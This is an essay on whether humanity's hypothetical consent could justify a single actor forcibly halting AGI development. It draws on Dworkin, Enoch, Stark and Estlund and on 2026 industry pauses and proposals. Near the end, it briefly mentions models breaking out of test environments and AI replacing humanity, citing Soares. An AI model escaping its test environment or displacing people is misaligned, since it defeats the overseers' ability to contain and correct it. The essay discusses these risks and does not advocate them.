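# Whether humanity's hypothetical agreement to halting AGI can be specified

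## The claim that humanity would have agreed to a halt

Hypothetical consent is agreement that people did not give but would give under stated conditions. Doctors rely on it when they operate on an unconscious patient, and political philosophers have used it for centuries to defend governments that their subjects never chose. In discussions of artificial intelligence, the idea comes up as a defense of one drastic act, stopping all work on artificial general intelligence worldwide without asking anyone. A company, a government or a small group of people that gained the power to do this could answer objections by saying that humanity would have agreed.

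The claim that humanity would have agreed to a halt is too vague to check as it stands. It leaves open what people would have agreed to, what the alternatives were, who counts as humanity, and whether the people in the thought experiment know more than real people do. Equally sensible ways of filling in these details can make the claim true or false. The difficulty is to fill them in without deciding the answer in advance.

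### What the actor does

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence usually means AI far beyond that. *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (Common Dreams, 2026) defines it as self-improving AI that far outstrips the best human minds in virtually every domain. The distinction matters in arguments about halting because a person can want AGI and still want nobody to build superintelligence.

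A decisive halt is an action that stops AGI development everywhere for a long time, whether or not those stopped accept it. Much of what newspapers call a pause does not meet this definition. In November 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, delayed training a new model by at least six weeks, as The Business Times reported in *‘Beyond our control’* (2026). That delay was voluntary and applied to only one company. A treaty would cover more developers, but it too would begin with governments that had agreed to it. The actor in the example gives no developer a choice, including developers in countries where nobody has heard of the actor.

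The older AI safety term "pivotal act" overlaps with this one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, defined a pivotal act as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. He wanted to keep the term narrow so that people wouldn't apply it to every useful piece of safety work, but its meaning broadened anyway. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, a forum post about the term, dates the term's spread to 2020 and after, with a surge once MIRI released a series of conversations in 2021, and suggests that most people picked it up from context without reading the definition. In common use, a pivotal act is a single step by which one actor changes the course of the world.

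Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, objected to plans of this sort in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He criticized a plan very close to the running example, in which one team with its own safe AGI forcibly shuts down all other AGI projects, even if nonviolently. Critch found the arguments for this plan flawed and added that the successful AI companies did not seem to believe in it. He contrasted the pivotal act with what he called a pivotal process, in which several states and companies each carry out part of a change and together reach the result that the single actor would have imposed.

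A pivotal process ends with some real agreement because the institutions that take part can refuse, though the agreement is only theirs and not that of everyone affected. A pivotal act has no stage at which institutions can refuse, so any agreement the actor claims has to be imagined.

Yudkowsky's definition of the older term, "pivotal act", also requires the act to be positive. An actor who describes the halt as a pivotal act has therefore already assumed that it turned out well, which is a large part of what the critics dispute. "Decisive halt" applies whether the halt saves everyone or deprives billions of people of a cure for what will kill them.

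### Why the actor appeals to hypothetical consent

People give actual consent when they say yes to a proposal put to them. They give tacit consent when they say nothing but act in a way that counts as a yes, as members do when they stay in a club after it changes its rules. They give retrospective consent when they approve of something already done. Hypothetical consent is what people would say yes to if the stated conditions held, though nobody actually says it.

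An actor who could choose between humanity's actual and hypothetical agreement to a halt would want actual agreement, but there are about eight billion people to ask and no institution that can ask them. OpenAI wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that people around the world should decide democratically on the bounds for AI systems, but admitted that it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for that. A vote on a worldwide halt would need such a mechanism. It would also need to reach people whose governments do not allow free votes, and its organizers would have to decide how to account for children.

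There may also be too little time to ask humanity whether it agrees to a halt. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, warned in late 2026 that the US Congress had "maybe a year" left to act, according to Common Dreams. If he is right, even one legislature may be too slow, and a global poll would be slower still. Asking would also warn everyone with a reason to resist, so an actor who waited for the answer might no longer be able to carry out a halt.

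These are good reasons for not asking, but an actor who expects the answer "no" has just as strong a motive to skip the question. Observers can't tell this actor from one with good reasons, since both say that there was no time and that people would have agreed.

The intermediate kinds of consent, tacit and retrospective, do not help much. Silence counts as consent only where people know of the proposal and can refuse it, and an unannounced halt meets neither condition. Retrospective approval comes too late to guide the decision. It is also hard to interpret, because after a successful halt nobody can see the catastrophe it prevented or learn whether there was one to prevent, and people tend to accept the world they have.

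The remaining option is hypothetical consent, which requires no vote and no delay. That ease is suspicious, and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Even someone who rejects his objection still has to find out whether humanity would have agreed to a halt.

### What a complete claim contains

A specification is a full statement of the claim, with nothing left for the listener to fill in. It has six parts.

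1. The halt. What stops, for how long, and what do people lose by it? A ten-year stop and a permanent one are different proposals, and someone may gladly accept the first and refuse the second.
2. The alternative, meaning what happens if there is no halt. The parties might compare the halt with an unrestrained race between companies, or with slower development under supervision. Against the race the halt looks a good deal better.
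3. The parties. These could be all living people, only adults, or also people not yet born.
4. Their information. Real people know little about AI and reason about it unevenly. Most versions of hypothetical consent therefore idealise them, which is to say that they change real people in some respect (more facts, better reasoning, less bias) before asking what those people would agree to.
5. The rule of choice, which turns many individual answers into one answer for humanity. A majority is one such rule and unanimity another.
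6. The probabilities: how likely a catastrophe is with the halt and without it, and whose estimate of this the parties use.

An example with three people is enough to show how much each part matters. If AGI never arrives, Ruth, who is old, can expect to live another 8 years, Omar another 40, and Lin, who is a child, another 70.

Suppose that without a halt AGI comes at once and either kills everyone or goes well, in which case medical progress gives each of the three another nine years. Each wants to maximise their expected years of life, and a majority decides. If the chance that AGI kills everyone is *p*, a person with *L* years left expects (1 − *p*) × (*L* + 9) years without the halt and *L* years with it. Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, so the two ends of his range can serve as values for *p*.

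| Chance of catastrophe | Ruth (8 years if halted) | Omar (40 years if halted) | Lin (70 years if halted) | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 15.3 without the halt: refuses | 44.1 without the halt: refuses | 71.1 without the halt: refuses | No halt |
| 20 per cent | 13.6 without the halt: refuses | 39.2 without the halt: agrees | 63.2 without the halt: agrees | Halt |

Nobody agrees to the halt at the low end of the scientist's stated range of risk, but two of the three do at the high end. The nine extra years are an invented figure, chosen so that the turning point falls inside his range, and a different figure would move it. If a good outcome adds a hundred years instead of nine, all three refuse even at 20 per cent risk. Lin, for example, would expect 136 years without the halt and 70 with it. If the figure stays at nine years and the risk at 20 per cent, but agreement must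 be unanimous rather than by majority, Ruth's refusal blocks the halt. She refuses because, with 8 years left, she has little to lose and a lot to gain.

The actor's claim should be judged on the specifications that someone could reasonably defend. Someone can always find a specification on which the claim fails, but this doesn't make the claim empty, because some specifications are irrelevant, such as what humanity would agree to if it believed that the risk was zero. The claim is determinately true if humanity would agree under every defensible specification, determinately false if it would refuse under every one, and indeterminate if it would agree under some and refuse under others. Philosophers have treated vague words in a similar way. On one well-known view, a sentence containing a vague word is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the word precise.

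An indeterminate verdict differs from ordinary ignorance. In the toy case, everyone knows exactly what Ruth, Omar and Lin would choose at each level of risk, so a better survey would reveal nothing new about them. A reason to rule out some specifications would help. With nine extra years at stake and a majority rule, the answer changes at a risk of about 18 per cent, so strong evidence that the true risk is well below that would change the verdict from indeterminate to no.

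The actor needs a determinate yes. If the verdict is indeterminate, the actor can honestly say only that humanity would have agreed under certain assumptions, which the actor chose. Anyone who can dismiss inconvenient specifications as unreasonable can produce a determinate answer at will, so the word "reasonably" needs as much scrutiny as the six parts do.

### The question in late 2026

In the autumn of 2026 leading developers began to stop parts of their own work and to say publicly that the pace worried them, though nobody has carried out a decisive halt. In September OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models to work on safety and security, which it said came at a "real competitive cost", as NDTV Profit reported in *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Anthropic announced its six-week delay on 30 November. On the same day its chief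 executive, Dario Amodei, asked for the US government to have the power to halt development of any model too powerful to contain easily, according to The Business Times.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants AGI development to end. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argued for slowing AI development but called stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wanted limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Some politicians go further, including Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, who called in November for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

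President Trump rejects even a slowdown. He sees AI leadership as a contest with China, according to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026), and he prefers voluntary safeguards to stricter federal rules. His administration met the signatories of its voluntary AI accord on 3 December. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These commitments cover how companies build and monitor their models, not whether anyone should build AGI.

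The actor in the example might instead point to public opinion. An AP-NORC survey of 2,140 American adults in late September found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly, according to *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (IBTimes UK, 2026). The survey is good evidence of unease but only weakly supports the claim that humanity would consent to a halt. People who think AI is developing too quickly may want it slowed rather than halted, and American adults are only about one in thirty of the world's people.

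The refusals are just as hard to apply to a decisive halt. Amodei's first reason against stopping is that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and Trump has a similar worry about China. Both are objections to a halt that binds only one side. A decisive halt would also stop Chinese developers, so these objections don't establish that either man would refuse it. Amodei's other reasons do apply. He expects great benefits from AI and believes people can build it safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His answer to the actor would therefore depend on how likely he thinks a catastrophe is, as Omar's and Lin's answers do.

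## What a hypothetical agreement can do

Even if humanity would have agreed to a halt, an actor who halts AGI still has to say what that agreement is for. Hypothetical consent has spread beyond medicine and political philosophy, and Wennberg notes in *Modeling Hypothetical Consent* (2003) that it now appears in court opinions. The actor could want such consent for any of four purposes.

1. Binding people. A developer whom the actor orders to stop would have a duty to comply, much as if it had signed a contract.
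2. Permitting the act. Shutting down other people's laboratories normally requires their consent, and the actor would claim that hypothetical consent is good enough.
3. Justifying the halt as an arrangement. Everyone would have reason to accept a world without AGI development, which leaves open who may impose it.
4. Providing evidence. If people would choose the halt, that suggests it is good for them.

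### Dworkin's objection

Dworkin's *The Original Position* (1973) replies to John Rawls, who had defended two principles of justice by arguing that people ignorant of their own talents and tastes would choose them. Dworkin granted that they would, but asked why this should matter to people who never made the choice.

If someone misjudges his own interests and signs a contract with bad terms, his agreement is still a reason to hold him to them. Dworkin's example of the painting shows that a hypothetical agreement doesn't provide the same reason. A man who doesn't know what his painting is worth would have sold it for $100 on Monday, but nobody made him an offer. On Tuesday he discovers that it is valuable. It would be unfair for a court to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the grounds that he would have agreed on Monday.

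The objection can be set out in five steps.

1. An agreement binds someone only if it gives a reason to hold them to the terms that does not depend on how good the terms are.
2. An actual agreement gives such a reason because the person did something, namely agree.
3. A person who would have agreed, but did not, has done nothing of the kind.
4. Any reason for holding that person to the terms must therefore come from somewhere else, such as the fairness of the terms.
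5. So a hypothetical agreement does not bind.

Ruth's case from the toy example has the same structure as the painting case. When she had as many years left as Omar has now, she would have accepted the halt at a 20 per cent risk, as he does. Now that she is old, she refuses. Anyone who enforced the halt against her because she would once have agreed would be treating her as the court treats the painting's owner.

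Some philosophers have tried to restore the binding force that Dworkin denied to hypothetical agreements. Fox (2014), in *Party to the Hypothetical Contract*, ties obligation to what people lose when they act against their practical identity, roughly their understanding of who they are. In his account, hypothetical consent shows what follows from the core principles of that identity. People who betray those principles lose something in their own eyes, but they impose that loss on themselves. So even if Fox is right, it's hard to see how an outside actor gains any claim on them.

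### The redundancy objection

In an example from Dworkin, two people playing poker find in the middle of a hand that the deck is one card short. One suggests throwing in the hand, but the other refuses because he knows he is going to win. The first player can say, "You would have agreed to this if we had discussed it before we started," and that is probably true. But the suggestion is good because it's fair and sensible, and the winning player's imaginary agreement adds nothing to that. If he could show that the solution was unfair, he wouldn't also have to explain away an agreement, because he never made one.

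Sometimes the hypothetical agreement doesn't even point to a good reason. Dworkin supposes that the player would have accepted the rule only because he badly wanted a game and the other player insisted. The player can then say he was lucky that nobody proposed the rule. Similarly, a small AI company might have agreed to a halt because its only chip supplier demanded it. That would be evidence of the supplier's bargaining power, but not of the halt's fairness.

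The philosopher David Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, puts the redundancy objection in a precise form, which he calls the Transitivity Argument. Applied to the halt, it goes like this:

1. The actor may halt AGI because humanity would agree to it.
2. Humanity would agree because of certain underlying reasons, say a one-in-five chance that AGI kills everyone.
3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.
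4. So the actor may halt AGI because of the one-in-five chance.
5. So the agreement does no work in justifying the halt.

Enoch accepts the argument through step 4 but denies that step 5 follows. The philosopher David Estlund does the same in *Normative Consent and Authority*. He points out that a reason can rest on a deeper reason and still be a reason, just as a house's foundations rest on rock and still hold up the house.

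Enoch adds a test for when the agreement itself matters. Different molecular structures can make a substance soluble in water, and a biologist may need to know only that it is soluble. Similarly, a patient might accept treatment because she fears death, loves her family or wants to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor may treat her in all of these cases, it matters that she would agree but not why.

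The actor's claim could pass this test if people would have agreed as they are, for their own varied reasons. It is less likely to pass if the claim is that humanity would have agreed had it been rational. Enoch thinks the redundancy objection is harder to answer in that case, because asking what people would accept if they were rational may already be asking how good the reasons are. An actor who has corrected everyone's reasoning about the risk of AGI might as well present that reasoning without appealing to agreement.

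Cynthia Stark, in *Hypothetical Consent and Political Legitimacy*, replies to the objection that hypothetical agreement isn't redundant, because it is what makes a rule reasonable. Her example is the card game Hearts, which some people play with a rule against throwing a heart on the first trick. The rule makes winning depend more on skill than on the deal. Stark says it is reasonable because players who want a game of skill would choose it, and that card games have no further standard of reasonableness for those players to get right or wrong.

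Stark acknowledges that this reply assumes neither God nor nature supplies a standard of justice apart from what people have reason to accept. It is therefore unavailable to anyone who thinks risking human extinction is wrong regardless of what people would choose. The reply also shifts the dispute to how the choosers should be described. Stark admits that ideal card players might prefer games of luck, and people arguing about AGI could likewise disagree about whether ideal humans care more about safety or about discovery.

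Hypothetical agreement can serve as evidence even if it is redundant. Enoch compares this to a Christian who asks what Jesus would do. She can treat Jesus's choice as a good guide to what is right without thinking that his choice makes an act right. A guide is useful when it is easier to consult than the thing it points to, but hypothetical agreement to a halt often isn't easier. To learn whether Omar would agree, the actor first has to estimate the risk, which is the hardest part of deciding whether to halt. The actor can still learn from what people would choose how much they value extra years of life compared with their children's safety.

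### A justified halt and the right to enforce it

Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, defends hypothetical consent as a way to establish legitimacy but not obligation. By legitimacy she means that a political principle or arrangement is justified, and by obligation that people must obey it. Legitimacy is necessary for obligation but does not guarantee it. An American in the United States can regard the Canadian government as entirely legitimate and have no duty to obey its laws.

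Stark accepts that Dworkin's objection succeeds against anyone who uses hypothetical consent to justify force. If a woman agrees to pay $25 to have her garden weeded and then doesn't pay, the man who weeded it may claim the money. But if he weeds it unasked and then says that she would have agreed to pay him, he has no right to take anything. In Stark's words, "Only actual consent sanctions coercion." Hypothetical consent can still show that people have reason to accept a principle of their own free will.

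An ordinary policy can be justified before anyone has the power to enforce it, because a legislature debates and passes it before handing it to the police. The actor can't separate these steps, because a decisive halt includes enforcement from the start. If Stark is right, humanity's hypothetical agreement could show that a world without AGI development is a good arrangement, but the actor would still need a separate argument for imposing it.

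Rawls made such an argument for states, based on people's natural duty to support and comply with just institutions that exist and apply to them. The actor who halts AGI can't easily use this argument, because on the day of the halt the actor has the power to stop everyone else, but there is no institution yet for them to comply with. If the halt lasted, it might become an institution, and people might then have a duty to comply with it because it was just and in force.

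Thomas Hill (2001), in *Hypothetical Consent in Kantian Constructivism*, reaches a similar limit by a different argument. Kant imagined a "kingdom of ends", a community whose members make the moral laws they live under. In Hill's reconstruction, these legislators are perfectly rational and suitably informed, and they have a will for or against every permission or prohibition anyone might propose. A prohibition holds if fully rational legislators would have to will it. Hypothetical consent here is a test for moral rules, including the rules about when actual consent is necessary. Hill observes that "he consented, so it is permissible" always depends on some practice, such as lending money, that itself needs moral evaluation.

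An actor who took this test seriously would have to propose a general rule to the legislators, rather than ask permission to halt AGI on this occasion. The rule would be something like "anyone with the power to halt a technology may do so alone when convinced that it threatens everyone", which would also cover actors who are wrongly convinced. Even if the legislators approved it, they would not be authorising force, because, as Hill notes, the kingdom of ends is not a legal system and its laws carry no sanctions.

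Hill also warns that people who cannot rationally will something need not rationally will its opposite, because in some contexts they would will neither. An actor therefore cannot infer that everyone would will a halt from the premise that nobody could rationally will an unrestrained race to AGI. There are also ways to avoid a race without halting.

### The unconscious patient

An unconscious woman arrives in an emergency room and will die without a blood transfusion. Doctors normally need consent to give one, and she can't give it. It seems clear that the doctor may go ahead, and the natural explanation is that she would have said yes.

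Dworkin accepted that hypothetical consent matters in the doctor's case but did not think this hurt his argument. When the doctor has to decide, the patient is already inclined toward treatment, so she loses nothing by not being consulted. In the painting example, by contrast, the court uses what the owner would have said on Monday to override what he actually says on Wednesday.

Enoch varies the case to find out what hypothetical agreement contributes. One unconscious patient is a Christian Scientist who would refuse the transfusion on religious grounds. Another would refuse because he is terrified of needles. Enoch thinks the doctor may treat the man who fears needles but isn't sure whether the doctor may treat the Christian Scientist. He is sure that treating her is more troubling, even though both patients would refuse.

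Enoch suggests that the two refusals differ in how closely they reflect the person's deep commitments. The man may regard his fear as something that happens to him and wish he could be rid of it, while the Christian Scientist identifies with her faith and wants it to guide what she does. Treating her against her faith violates something close to the core of who she is. Enoch calls the value at stake non-alienation, which means living in line with one's deep commitments. Hypothetical consent can serve this value because what people would agree to under the right conditions reveals those commitments.

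People also care about deciding for themselves, which Enoch calls sovereignty. His daughter sometimes refuses to pass him the salt because she worries about his health. No deep commitment of his is at stake, but if he insists and she still refuses, she is overriding a decision that is his to make. Saying that he would have decided differently under better conditions doesn't help. Where sovereignty matters, Enoch thinks Dworkin was right and hypothetical consent is no consent at all.

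Enoch applies this to politics and concludes that hypothetical consent cannot make political authority legitimate. A dictator might govern in a way that suits everyone's deep commitments, and this would count in the dictator's favor, but the people would still have no say. Similarly, halting AGI might suit what most people care about most deeply, but one actor would still have decided for everyone.

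The actor could answer that the emergency makes the halt more like the transfusion than a dictatorship. The transfusion is an easy case because the doctor can be confident about what the patient values, the treatment affects only her, nobody is refusing, and there is no time to ask.

A doctor who knows nothing else about a stranger can be almost certain that the stranger wants to live, and that is enough to decide whether to give her blood. It isn't enough to decide whether to halt AGI, because the same wish to live can lead Ruth to refuse a halt and Lin to accept it. The actor would also have to know how people weigh a chance of catastrophe against what AGI might give them. The AP-NORC survey doesn't show how people make that trade-off, and many of the world's people have probably never considered it.

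Estlund distinguishes two kinds of hypothetical consent. He imagines a saxophonist who can either lose the fingers of his left hand to surgery or let a disease spread until he can no longer sing. The doctor should go by what this man cares about, even if something else would be better for him. Estlund calls this attitude-based consent, because it relies on beliefs and desires that the patient really has. Standard-based consent relies instead on stipulated attitudes. It is what anyone would accept if they met some standard of rationality or morality. An actor who doesn't know what billions of people want can easily end up relying on the standard-based kind. Estlund is more doubtful that this kind has any connection with people's wills.

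With a transfusion, the person who benefits also bears any harm, whereas with a halt, Lin gains the years that Ruth loses. Knowing exactly what every person would say wouldn't resolve this conflict, because a person's consent normally permits only what is done to that person. For example, a doctor can't justify operating on one patient on the grounds that another patient would agree to it.

However, it isn't obvious that the actor needs Ruth's permission. She loses a benefit that other people might have produced for her, and she may have had no right to it. The actor would ordinarily need the developers' consent, because the actor is shutting down their work. To say "humanity would have agreed" is then to claim that most people's agreement overrides the developers' refusal. That is a claim to political authority, which the patient case doesn't support.

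The actor might reply that the developers are the ones who need consent, because they are exposing everyone to a risk of death. This is a serious argument, but if it works, it works because people may defend themselves and others against a grave threat without the consent of whoever creates it. The actor would have to show that the threat is real and the force proportionate, and humanity's hypothetical agreement would matter little.

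Unlike the unconscious patient, many developers and governments would refuse a halt. An example from Enoch, loosely based on one of John Stuart Mill's, seems to help the actor here. A man is about to cross a bridge without knowing that it is unstable. A bystander shares no language with him and an interpreter will take time to arrive, so the bystander holds him back. Perhaps this is permissible even though the man is refusing, because he would agree if he knew the bridge was unstable.

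The leading developers have already heard the warning about AGI. They disagree about how dangerous it is and about what to do, so the actor can't assume that they refuse to stop because they lack some fact. In the bridge case, the bystander is justified in holding someone back only until an interpreter arrives to explain the danger. At most, this supports a short stop while the actor explains the danger of AGI, not a decisive halt, which lasts much longer.

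The lack of time also limits what hypothetical agreement can justify. A doctor can treat an unconscious patient without asking if she would die before waking up, but once she is awake the doctor has to ask before doing anything more. A halt that lasts for years leaves time to ask, so an actor who relies on the patient case should begin asking people as soon as the immediate danger has passed, and should be ready to end the halt if they say no.

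People may also mind not having been asked. Enoch mentions the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would gladly lend a book to anyone who asked, but would resent someone taking it without asking. Billions of people might feel the same about a halt, and they would have a complaint even if it were true that they would have said yes.

### When refusing would be wrong

Estlund (2005), in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, offers a way to deal with refusals. He starts from the ordinary view that nobody has authority over a person without that person's consent. On this view, consent given under threat or through serious misunderstanding is void, but a refusal always counts. Estlund asks why a refusal shouldn't also be void when it is morally wrong. If it is void, the moral situation is the same as if the person had consented, which he calls normative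 consent.

In Estlund's example, a flight attendant trying to help the injured after a plane crash says to a passenger called Joe, "You! I need you to do as I say!" It would be wrong for Joe to refuse. On the ordinary view, refusing would still free him from her authority, so he would escape it only by behaving despicably. Estlund finds this implausible and concludes that Joe is under her authority whatever he says.

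He defines authority as the power to create a duty by giving an order, beyond any duty to do what is sensible. If the flight attendant tells Joe to fetch bandages and Joe correctly thinks they should look for fresh water first, he should normally still fetch the bandages. He would not have to obey if the attendant's mistake were more serious.

In *Normative Consent and Authority*, Estlund extends the idea to people who were never asked. If their refusal would have been void, it makes no difference that nobody asked them. This seems to suit an actor who halts AGI without warning, because people who would have been wrong to refuse would already be under the actor's authority.

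But the actor would now be making a different claim. "Humanity would have agreed" is about what people would choose, whereas normative consent depends on what they would have been obliged to choose. In Estlund's example, if eating a sandwich is the only permissible thing to do, then someone who acted rightly would eat it, whether or not he is hungry. An actor who relies on normative consent therefore doesn't need to find out what anyone wants.

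The actor needs to show that refusing would be wrong, which opponents of a halt deny. Joe's duty is easy to see because there are injured people in front of him and the flight attendant has the training and position to direct the rescue. People dispute both the danger from AGI and the actor's competence to judge it. Estlund also acknowledges that some refusals keep their effect even when they are wrong. If someone wrongly refuses to be touched, others normally still may not touch her. The actor would have to explain why disabling a company's computers is more like giving orders after a crash than like touching someone who has said no.

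Other philosophers doubt that normative consent creates authority. *Consent & Its Cousins* (Edmundson 2011) argues that consent theories, including Estlund's, can't claim enough of the virtues of real consent to justify political obligation. *Occam's Razor and Non-Voluntarist Accounts of Political Authority* (Maring 2017) rejects every account on which people can come under authority without doing anything to accept it. In Maring's opening example, a leader seizes control of a group during a disaster. The members ought to do what she says because she tells them to do the right things, but that alone doesn't give her authority over them.

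The two views give different results when the actor makes a mistake. Suppose the actor orders a halt and, out of excessive caution, also orders the shutdown of a harmless program that predicts protein shapes. The scientists who run the program may have to comply with this order too if the actor has the kind of authority Estlund describes, but they can carry on if the only reason to obey is that the actor's orders are right.

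### What each use would license

Permission for the actor to enforce a halt would not by itself oblige anyone to comply. A boxer who steps into the ring permits his opponent to punch him, but he may still duck. Even if hypothetical consent allowed the actor to shut down a laboratory, its staff might do nothing wrong by moving their work elsewhere. The actor could forbid that only if the agreement also bound the staff.

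| Use of the agreement | What it would license | What the actor would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Binding people | A duty not to resist the halt | An answer to Dworkin, or that refusing would be wrong |
| Permitting the act | Permission to enforce the halt | That the halt resembles the treatment of an unconscious patient |
| Justifying the arrangement | A reason for people to accept the halt willingly | That people have reason to accept it, with a separate argument for force |
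| Providing evidence | A defence against blame | That the actor had good grounds for believing people would agree |

An actor has to show the least when using hypothetical agreement as a defence against blame. Dworkin's example is a transfusion patient who recovers, perhaps converts to a new religion, and condemns the doctor. The doctor can reply that there was every reason to think the patient would have agreed. A doctor who was wrong about this but had good evidence would deserve less blame than one who never considered the question. An actor who judged honestly and carefully what people would accept could make the same defence even without a determinate yes.

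Such a defence excuses the actor without making the halt permissible. Enoch allows for a position in between, where consent makes an act less seriously wrong but still wrong. Even if boxing is immoral, punching a willing opponent is not as bad as punching a stranger in the street. Humanity's hypothetical agreement might likewise make the halt less seriously wrong, but the developers would still be entitled to resist it.

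## Stating the halt and what it is compared with

Humanity has to agree to a particular halt, whatever the actor wants its agreement for. Similarly, a patient who agrees to have her appendix removed has not agreed to have a kidney removed.

People deciding whether to accept a halt need to know five things about it.

1. What stops. This could be only the training of models stronger than today's, or also research into better algorithms and the manufacture of advanced chips.
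2. When the halt begins and how long it lasts.
3. What would end it. It could end on a fixed date, after a vote, when scientists agree that AGI is safe, or whenever the actor chooses.
4. Who enforces it and by what force. Inspectors might seal a data center, hackers might disable it, or an air force might bomb it.
5. What happens to existing AI systems, including any that the actor owns.

Whether someone would agree to a halt can depend on when it starts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that a pause probably improves safety most once developers have a system capable of AGI but have not yet released it, because researchers can then test the system itself. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks a pause in 2023 made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak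 ones of the time. Someone who accepts this reasoning might refuse a halt today but agree to one later, while someone who fears that AGI will arrive without warning would want the halt early.

Existing systems are easy to overlook when describing a halt. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that if developers stopped building anything more powerful tomorrow, people could still use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as they do now. People would lose future improvements under such a halt. If the actor also switched off today's models, they would lose tools they already rely on.

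The actor's own system raises a harder problem. In the plan that Critch criticized, a team with its own AGI shuts down everyone else's projects. If the team then keeps its AGI, people would be agreeing to let one group have AGI, and many who would accept a world without AGI would refuse that.

### The terms of four proposals

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares proposed the most sweeping terms in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Bostrom describes their plan, nations would enforce a global ban on advanced AI, its computing infrastructure and research into better AI algorithms. The treaty would have no time limit, but Bostrom notes that they seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, and suggest creating genetically engineered geniuses to guide the transition. So even a supporter of this treaty may not want a permanent halt.

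The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, released the narrower *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025, with Hinton among the signatories, as reported in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be built "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". It doesn't specify who would enforce the prohibition, how many scientists must agree or how much public support counts as strong. It describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, so a company could build a system that only matches people at most work without breaking the prohibition, whereas a decisive halt would also stop that company.

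The requirement of public buy-in also matters to the actor. When the Future of Life Institute announced the Statement, it complained that AI companies were proceeding without "broad public consent". An actor who makes the same complaint also has to ask people at some point, because "buy-in" means support that people actually give.

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, from July 2026, asked the US government to back international work on technical and political ways to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed it, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The letter does not propose a halt, and a person could support developing ways to pace AI without ever wanting them used.

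The open letter's signatories disagree about what should happen next. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected their comments in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026). Dean Ball of OpenAI does not know whether or when a slowdown may be necessary. His colleague Micah Carroll thinks the world may urgently want a slowdown or even an indefinite ban in the near future. Another OpenAI employee wrote, "I'm not in favor of stopping." Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, thinks it was deliberately worded so that people with different views of the danger could sign it.

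Soares objected to this vagueness. The letter mentions buying time to address "emerging risks". He pointed out that readers could take this to mean today's models breaking out of test environments, while signatories could mean AI replacing humanity. He also doubted that security measures or oversight would do much against machines that improve themselves. He and the executives who signed want time for different reasons, and they would probably disagree about how much is enough.

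Amodei signed the letter and in September set out his own plan, in which "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Developers in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He believes even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk.

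According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, Amodei's plan includes a full pause, but only as the last of four levels of possible coordination with China. The lowest level is a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons. In November, Amodei added that US law should set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

| Proposal | What would stop | What would end the stop | Who would act | Why a supporter might refuse a decisive halt |
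|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty | Advanced AI, its computing infrastructure and algorithm research | No fixed end | Governments | Wants states to agree to it first |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and control, plus strong public buy-in | Not specified | May want AGI short of superintelligence |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nothing yet | Does not apply | The US government, with other countries | May want the option to slow down and hope never to use it |
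| Amodei's September plan | Nothing at first; progress slows | No fixed end | Companies, then governments | Wants companies to keep building AI |

Someone can therefore support one proposal and oppose another. Anyone who counts the supporters of all four proposals as supporters of a halt is including people who would refuse a halt.

### What would happen without the halt

People also have to know what they would get if they said no. There are at least three plausible alternatives to a decisive halt.

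A halt can be compared with an unrestrained race, in which every developer goes as fast as it can. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting although all would do better by cooperating. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI wrote into its safety framework in 2025 that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections.

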